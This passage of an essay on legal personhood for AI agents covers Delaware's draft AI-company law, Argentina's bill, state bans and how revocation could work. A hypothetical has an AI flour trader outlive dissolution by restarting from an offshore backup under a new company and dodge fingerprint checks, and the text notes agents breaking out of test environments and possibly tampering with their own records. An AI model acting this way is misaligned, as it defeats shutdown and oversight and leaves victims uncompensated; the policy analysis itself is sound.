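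Hawaii acted first, when its governor signed a similar law, Act 11, in May 2026. It takes effect in July 2027. A local think tank and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, have each sued over the law, and both cases are before the same federal judge. As of November 13, she had not ruled on either request to block it, according to Wing (2026) in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, published by a group that supports the law. The state's Attorney General is also leaving office, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask the nominee whether he will defend the law. Tester (2026), a former senator from Montana who campaigned for the initiative, writes in *Montana's plan to curb election spending* that legislatures in 19 other states considered versions in 2026.

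The legal theory comes from Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In Common Dreams' *How Do You Get Money Out of Politics Without Overturning Citizens United?*, he says, "It's not regulation; it's redefinition." On this view, *Citizens United* limits what a state may do to a company that already has the power to spend on elections, but no court has held that a state must grant that power.

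The theory closely resembles an earlier argument by Justice William Rehnquist, in his dissent in *Bellotti*. He quoted Marshall's description of the corporation from the Dartmouth case and concluded that a state need not give the corporations it creates a liberty to speak about politics. The majority in *Citizens United* came close to answering this argument directly when it said that a state cannot require companies to give up free-speech rights in exchange for the special advantages it gives them.

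It is also doubtful that a separate "power to spend on elections" exists for a state to withhold. The bakery buys an advertisement for a candidate the same way it buys one for its bread, by paying its own money under a contract. A law that lets it buy only the bread advertisement looks a lot like a ban on one kind of message. If a state could avoid this problem by calling the ban a limit on corporate powers, it could presumably also define companies as lacking the power to resist unreasonable searches. Moore's argument is also weaker for out-of-state companies, since Montana did not create them.

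The present Supreme Court would probably reject the theory, although nobody has tested it in this form. For AI, the dispute matters most as a guide to which powers are safe to grant. Even if Montana loses, states will still control powers that the Constitution does not protect. For example, a legislature could create AI companies that may not own other companies, or may not hold more than a fixed amount of property. Political spending is the liberty it would find hardest to withhold, and probably the one most voters would least want an AI to have.

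### What revocation would end for an AI

When New York dissolved the North River company, it was clear what the judgment applied to. A judgment ending an AI's personhood could apply to several things, including its weights or a running instance. The *weights* are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. A *running instance* is one copy of the program at work on a computer, usually with its own instructions and a stored record of what it has done. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once, working for unrelated employers.

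A legislature would have to decide which of these is the legal person, since that determines what a court could take away.

| If the legal person is | Revocation ends | What might continue |
|---|---|---|
| A registered company that uses the software | The register entry and the power to own, contract and sue | The software, wherever somebody has a copy |
| One running instance with its memory | That instance | New instances of the same model, perhaps with a saved copy of the memory |
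| The weights | Every lawful use of that file | Hidden copies, and versions that somebody has slightly retrained |
| All copies and their retrained descendants | Every lawful use of the whole family | Only copies that nobody finds |

Each row gives the state a stronger sanction than the one before, but also harms more uninvolved parties. The AI shops described earlier ran on Anthropic's and Google's models, which many other businesses also use. If the state withdrew the right to run those models' weights because one shop broke the law, the other businesses would lose them too.

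Making the company the legal person is therefore the most workable choice for most purposes. A company can hold money to compensate victims, and its corporate documents can state which software it is responsible for. But revoking its charter ends only the company, which is the easiest part of the arrangement to replace.

The grounds for revocation also affect the agent's incentives. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that expects to lose its rights has less reason to keep trading peacefully. With one trade a week, a 3 per cent chance each year of losing them for no reason would be enough to make peaceful trade the worse choice. Revocation that depends on the agent's conduct has the opposite effect, since it gives the agent something to lose by misbehaving. This favours something like Finch's standard, which allows revocation only for grave cause and after a court hearing, over a status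 that a minister could cancel at will.

### One trader, registered twice

Suppose the memberless flour trader, Rye Road LLC, sells untested flour, poisons several hundred people, and keeps selling after a court has told it to stop. The Attorney General asks the court to cancel its registration. The court agrees and appoints a receiver, who takes control of the bank account, the servers and the software on them. Rye Road has $200,000 in total and its victims have claims of $5 million, so each victim gets four cents on the dollar before costs.

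Some months earlier, however, the software had stored a backup of its weights and memory with a hosting company abroad, as an ordinary precaution against fire, and paid for two years in advance. A week after the judgment, a filing agent in another state registers Field Lane LLC for a client he has never met. The backup starts running with the same list of mills and the same customers, and it skips the tests as before.

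Field Lane is on the register as a new person. Legally, it never poisoned anyone and owes the victims nothing, just as Aron Salomon's company was separate from Salomon. The receiver can ask a court to recover any money Rye Road secretly moved abroad along with the backup, because a company that cannot pay its debts may not give its property away. She may also control whatever legal rights Rye Road had in the software, and could try to stop Field Lane from using it. But she cannot recover the software as she could recover a van, because Rye Road's copy is still on the servers she seized.

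The victims can argue that Field Lane is a continuation of Rye Road and should take on its debts. American courts sometimes hold a successor liable for this reason, but they usually look for the same owners and managers. Neither company has owners. A judge could reasonably decide that identical weights, memories and customers amount to the same management, but the ruling would be novel. It would also be harder to justify if somebody had first retrained the software and wiped its memory, because the two companies might then have little in common beyond similarly trained software.

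People do this too. A builder may let his company go bankrupt and then start another with the same vans. British law responds by restricting the director personally. A director whose company goes into insolvent liquidation generally may not run another under a similar name for five years, and a court can ban an unfit director from managing any company for up to fifteen. Such bans work, when they do, because a director has one body and one identity, and can be imprisoned for breaking the ban.

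A register of AI companies could try to follow the software in a similar way. It could require each company to file a digital fingerprint of its weights, which is a short code computed from the file. It could then refuse any new company whose fingerprint matched a banned one. This would catch Field Lane if the backup were an exact copy. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so the check would stop careless offenders and accidental repeats more reliably than deliberate evasion. Inspectors could compare how two systems behave, but this is slower and less certain, and a company might lie about what it runs.

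The Arthur Andersen case suggests that pressure would work better if applied through the suppliers a company depends on. Field Lane can copy its software for almost nothing, but it can't copy an insurance policy, a bank account, a contract for computing power or a licence to sell food. If the law required each of these suppliers to find out who built the system, who filed the papers and whether the same software had run a dissolved company, Field Lane would have trouble making its first sale. The requirement would also give a person such as the filing agent a reason to ask who his client was. The scheme would still fail if one careless bank or indifferent country were willing to deal with Field Lane, and companies have usually found such banks and countries without much difficulty.

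## How Delaware, Argentina and the states that ban AI personhood have treated the corporate model

A legislature that wants to give AI agents some legal standing has to decide whether the legal person will be the software or a company around it. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution, by 396 votes to 123, on making robots themselves "electronic persons". Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could pay victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

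More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic persons in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed them. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded, in a resolution on AI liability, that AI systems did not need legal personality. Delaware's 2026 proposal starts from the company instead.

### Delaware's company with an AI manager

Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI under relaxed rules, according to DeRobertis's *Gov. Meyer signs resolution to test AI in key industries*. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026, and would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). For now, an AIC could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state committee can exempt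 participants from particular rules.

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts on set goals without routine human supervision. This definition is close to List's conditions for agency and does not mention consciousness. The new legal person is the AIC, not the agent. The AIC can do business and go to court in its own name. The agent is its manager, and the draft counts the agent as a "person" only in that role.

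Suppose Harbor Bakery, Inc. sets up Harbor Flour AIC to buy flour and resell it to other bakeries. The AI agent can sign purchase contracts that bind Harbor Flour. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only Harbor Flour and its owner can enforce it. The owner can change the agent's structure, abilities and training at any time, as long as the agreement still describes them accurately. In Hohfeld's terms, the agent has duties and some powers, but no claims.

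The agent cannot take anyone to court either. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a July article for Fortune, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) wrote that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal work, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. But under section 81-702 of the draft, only the owner can bring a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. Oddly, this means nobody else can easily enforce the duties of loyalty and care that the owner owes the AIC.

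The draft calls the owner the member, and each AIC must have exactly one. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that rule, so Bayern's memberless company could not be an AIC. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC. But the draft does not expressly stop Harbor Flour from owning an ordinary LLC that is Harbor Flour's member. The state committee would have to notice this circular ownership and refuse it.

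The sisters who own the bakery could not apply to the sandbox themselves, because it admits only organisations formed under Delaware law. During the trial, the AIC's member would always be another company or similar body, and the people behind that body would not be members themselves. A separate part of the draft would let a person be a member, which may matter if the AIC continues after the trial.

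An AIC is also more restricted than an ordinary Delaware corporation in what it may do. Harbor Flour must describe its business in reasonable detail, rather than giving its purpose as any lawful activity, and it has powers only within that description. It may not be a bank. During the trial it may deal only with other organisations, and it must first tell them who its member is, when the trial will end, and that the state does not endorse it.

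### Whether the member's shield holds

Unlike an ordinary Delaware corporation, an AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of capital. Section 81-402 requires the member to contribute enough cash at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and to add more whenever needed to keep it so. The AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or cash equivalents. The draft gives no figure for the minimum.

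These rules respond to the judgment-proof problem, in which a party with little property has too little reason to be careful. How far they solve it depends on how a conflict within the draft is resolved. Section 81-303 protects the member from the AIC's debts, as limited liability normally does. But section 81-403 requires the member to pay the AIC any top-up due under section 81-402, and a creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf.

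Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $100,000, and Harbor Flour has $300,000 when it sells contaminated rye that causes $5 million of harm. Once the victims win a judgment for the full amount, Harbor Flour needs more than $5.1 million in assets to be adequately capitalized, so it is short by at least $4.8 million. On a literal reading, Harbor Bakery must contribute that sum, and the victims can force it to. They would be paid in full, almost entirely with the bakery's money. If Harbor Flour were an ordinary LLC, the bakery would normally lose only what it had invested.

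The bakery's lawyers would point out that section 81-303 protects a member from the AIC's debts even "indirectly, by way of contribution", a phrase that seems to describe exactly what the victims are asking for. The victims could reply that they are enforcing a different debt, the one the bakery owes to Harbor Flour, and that the test of adequate capital expressly counts contingent liabilities, which are debts that depend on a future event. If section 81-303 defeats their claim, the creditors' power in section 81-403 is of little use when they most need it.

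Two other provisions help the bakery. One protects the member from claims that the AIC was merely its agent or instrument, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted. Harbor Flour might have been adequately capitalized on the morning it sold the rye. The other provision limits what claimants can recover from the member of a dissolved AIC to the assets the member received after dissolution. The bakery could therefore dissolve Harbor Flour quickly and argue that its duty to add capital had ended. The victims would answer that the duty arose as soon as the rye caused harm.

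The draft's text supports both readings, which may explain why its critics disagree. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, who expects an "overly generous liability shield". But *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the form would give owners the intended protection. The draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, clearly wanted the shield to work. He told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, that people would form an AIC for the same reason they form any limited liability company, so that its owners are not automatically liable for its debts.

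Even if the victims' reading is right, the top-up is worth no more than the member's own property. Harbor Bakery could create a subsidiary with $400,000 and have it apply to the sandbox. The subsidiary would need to prove that it was adequately capitalized when it applied, but the draft does not require a member to keep its own reserve afterwards. Rich members therefore have far more to lose from the duty than poor ones, which gives applicants a reason to apply through the poorest company the committee will accept. The legislature could avoid this by requiring a guarantee from the parent company or by requiring insurance, which the draft allows an AIC to buy but does not make mandatory.

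The shield also has exceptions unrelated to capital. A member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include a violation the member merely should have known about. It is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. And it remains liable for its own conduct.

### What the company is presumed to know

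Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended. Fraud, for example, usually requires a knowingly false statement. Courts normally look for that knowledge in a company's staff, but Harbor Flour has no staff.

Section 81-103 presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This is probably the part of the draft that best fits agency-only personhood, since it makes a company answer for an agent without requiring a court to decide whether software has beliefs or intentions.

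However, the presumptions may go too far. A model trained on much of the internet could derive an enormous number of facts, including that rye can carry ergot. If a human miller forgets this, a court will probably call him careless, but Harbor Flour's agent would be presumed to have known about the danger, and perhaps to have intended the poisoning as a foreseeable result of selling untested flour. That could make it harder for the victims to get paid, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured intended.

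The draft does not explain what evidence would rebut a presumption. A record showing that the agent never considered ergot might be enough, or it might be irrelevant if the agent could have worked out the danger. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, also says it is uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice. The presumptions do not apply to the member, so victims who want to hold the bakery liable through the exception for fraud would still have to show what the bakery's own people knew.

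### How Delaware could shut an AIC down

New York's courts required grave cause to end a corporation. Under section 8009 of Delaware's draft, the sandbox administrator (the Secretary of State or someone she chooses) can suspend a participant at once and order the AIC dissolved. The administrator needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant has done, is doing or is about to do any of the listed acts, which include crimes, deceptive trade practices and anything harmful to the interests of the state or its residents.

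The participant can appeal to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. She also appoints two of its ten voting members, and the governor appoints four. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court are also members. The committee's decision is final and cannot be reviewed under the state's Administrative Procedures Act or otherwise appealed. A participant could perhaps still argue in court that the state took its property without due process, in violation of the US Constitution, since a state law cannot remove that protection.

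Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described a gentler procedure, in which officials ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. Under the draft, both officials and creditors can do this, and the court can choose a milder remedy. But the administrator does not have to use this procedure.

Such a wide power is easier to defend in a short trial than in a permanent law. Each test must end within 24 months, the sandbox closes after 30 months, and the Act expires 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extends it. The legislature also reserves the right to amend or repeal the AIC rules for every existing AIC, as states learned to do after the Dartmouth College case. Researchers would therefore learn little from the trial about Salib and Goldstein's idea that secure rights would give an AI a reason to cooperate. Harbor Flour's agent would have no rights, and the company it managed could cease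 to exist after a few days' suspicion.

The sections on winding up mostly follow ordinary company law, under which creditors are paid before owners. Known claimants get at least 120 days to respond to a notice, while other claimants have three years from a published notice. As in other Delaware dissolutions, the court can appoint a guardian for unknown claimants, but nobody represents the agent. The draft has no provision for claims still open when the Act expires, and it could easily expire before the three years are over.

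The draft is vaguest about the software. An applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to "terminate" its agent, which could mean deleting the agent or switching it off. The draft does not require anyone to destroy copies. The application form must cover past sanctions against the applicant and its key staff, but it does not have to cover whether the same software ran an AIC that the state dissolved. The committee could still ask for this information.

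An AIC does not have to own its agent either. If the bakery only licenses the software to Harbor Flour, the victims probably cannot get a court to order its sale, and the bakery can use it again the next day. The agent would avoid the kind of forced sale that Quern's creditors could have demanded, but only because it would belong to someone else.

### The argument over Delaware's draft

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies might cause. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, he hopes officials would keep dangerous businesses out of the sandbox, but says the proposal gives no assurance of it. The draft requires applicants to describe the risks to the public, but the checks it lists for the committee before approving a test mention protecting only the AIC's trading partners. That leaves out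 the people who eat Harbor Flour's rye, because they are customers of other bakeries.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez answered that the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. She and Nay also argue that software will trade on its own no matter what Delaware does. If no American state offers it a lawful form, they expect it to move offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach.

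Who is right depends on what would happen without the AIC. If the bakery would otherwise run the flour agent itself, it would owe the whole $5 million, and an AIC could only reduce that. But the bakery can already put the agent's business in an ordinary LLC, with no minimum capital and no duty to tell anyone that software is in charge. Harbor Flour would give its creditors more than that LLC would. It is still unclear, as Hoffman's question implies, why a business would accept these burdens. It might want an exemption from some licensing rule, or more certainty that a court will not treat the agent's acts as its own.

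The state has a financial motive too. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to that income, as Spotlight Delaware reported. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. The official promoting AICs would therefore also have the widest power to shut them down.

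Winning support for the proposal became harder after AI agents broke out of test environments over the summer. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, replied that those environments were technical sandboxes, meaning sealed computer systems, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said that nobody abandons the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is fair, but Delaware's rules depend on a record the agent keeps of its own actions. Fasken asks how anyone could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence.

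State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). His colleague Krista Griffith, a subcommittee member, stresses that the trial excludes the general public. She also says that a lawyer would review the agent's records, though the June draft requires the records but not a lawyer's review of them.

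In late October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the US House's main investigative committee, wrote to Meyer. He feared that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he also warned of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He asked for the state's documents by November 9, including its correspondence with consultants. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September. Meyer said that the letter had come days before an election and that the state would wait for the politics to calm down.

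Democrats won the House in that election (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer should lose the chair in January. His complaint about secrecy applies whether or not he is chair. The draft would exempt records that participants give regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, and *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies this exemption as a major question about the plan. The committee would publish a final report, but outsiders could not easily check it.

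As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature. Griffith said in October that the full AI Commission still had questions about it. The legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Argentina and the human administrator

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promoted what he calls a "non-human corporation", but his government's bill requires a human administrator. In Delaware's draft, software is the manager, and a person need only be available to act for the member.

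Whether a human is personally liable when an AI-run company causes harm could matter a good deal to victims. Argentina's 1972 companies law requires administrators to act with loyalty and the diligence of a good businessperson, and makes those who fail to do so personally liable, without limit, for the resulting damage. If the administrator of an AI-run company has the same duty, someone whose career and savings are at risk has a reason to watch the software. Delaware's draft requires a member to name an individual as its representative, but does not make the representative liable for anything the AIC does.

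Requiring a human administrator works only if he has the time and authority to stop the software. Solum's human trustee signed whatever the program prepared for thousands of trusts. An Argentine administrator might do the same for a modest fee, and a court might then hold him responsible for decisions he could not have followed.

Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari disagree about whether companies should run without people. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Harari said that countries have recognised companies, rivers and gods as legal persons, but humans always made the decisions for them. He warned that AI could manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company by itself. He urged political leaders to decide whether they want this before someone else decides for them.

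A supporter of Milei's idea can agree that AI would be the first legal person to make its own decisions, and reply that this is why it would be useful. Customers gain if software can run a business more cheaply than people can, and a country that refuses to register such businesses may only send them elsewhere. Harari's argument is a good reason to settle who pays and who can intervene before the first company opens, but it doesn't show that no arrangement could work. The bill's human administrator partly answers his objection, though it also makes the company less non-human than Milei's name for it suggests.

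### The states that say no

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather or astronomical objects. Both legislatures were at least as worried about rivers and lakes as about software, after New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person and campaigners sought similar rights in the United States.

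Neither law would clearly prevent a company like Harbor Flour, because an AIC is a company and Idaho and Utah still treat companies as legal persons. Utah might have to leave out the clause that counts an AI agent as a "person" when it acts as manager, but it could instead adopt a rule that software may manage a company. A judge who looked at the purpose of the ban might object that this gives AI most of the benefits of personhood under another name. The *Salomon* decision suggests the opposite answer, since the Lords would not treat a company and the person controlling it as one.

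House Bill 469, the stalled Ohio bill that Forrest and Caravello discuss, goes much further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them any form of legal personhood, and forbid them to marry, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. The ban on AI managers would make an Ohio version of the AIC impossible, because an AIC differs from other companies in having an AI agent as its manager. Missouri legislators have considered a similar bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, which would also ban AI managers. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard's House Bill 3546 is closer to the Idaho and Utah laws, since its main purpose is to establish that AI systems are not legal persons.

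An Ohio ban might not keep out a Delaware AIC. American courts usually let the state that chartered a company decide how it is managed, so an Ohio judge could accept that software runs Harbor Flour even if no Ohio company could be run that way. But the Ohio bill would also make an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm it causes. If Harbor Flour's rye poisoned people in Cleveland, they could argue that this rule makes Harbor Bakery liable despite Delaware's liability shield. The bakery would answer that Harbor Flour was the user. The outcome would then depend on who owned the software, which Delaware's draft does not specify.

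Bans on personhood and bans on AI managers therefore address different concerns. A ban on personhood stops an AI from holding rights itself, which Delaware does not propose to allow. A ban on AI managers keeps humans in charge, but it would also forbid a closely supervised trial. Delaware has a similar ban in medicine. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a state law that took effect in April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from being licensed as nurses, physicians or physician assistants.

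None of these measures protects an AI for its own sake. The table compares Delaware's draft with the European suggestion and the American bans.

| | Delaware's draft | Europe's "electronic person" | Idaho and Utah | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the rights** | The AIC | The robot, to an extent the Parliament never settled | People and organisations, not the AI | People and organisations, not the AI |
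| **Which human stands behind** | The people who run the member company, and an individual who represents it | Not settled | Whoever owns or uses the AI | The owner or user, and human managers in every company |
| **Who pays for harm** | The AIC, then perhaps the member through its duty to add capital | The robot, possibly with insurance or a fund | Whoever is liable under existing law | The owner or user, and sometimes the developer |
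| **Who can revoke the status** | The sandbox administrator, the committee, the Court of Chancery or the legislature | Not settled | The AI has no status to revoke | The AI has no status to revoke |
| **What protects the AI** | Nothing | Nothing specific, since the aim was to compensate victims | Nothing | Nothing, and the law would declare it non-sentient |
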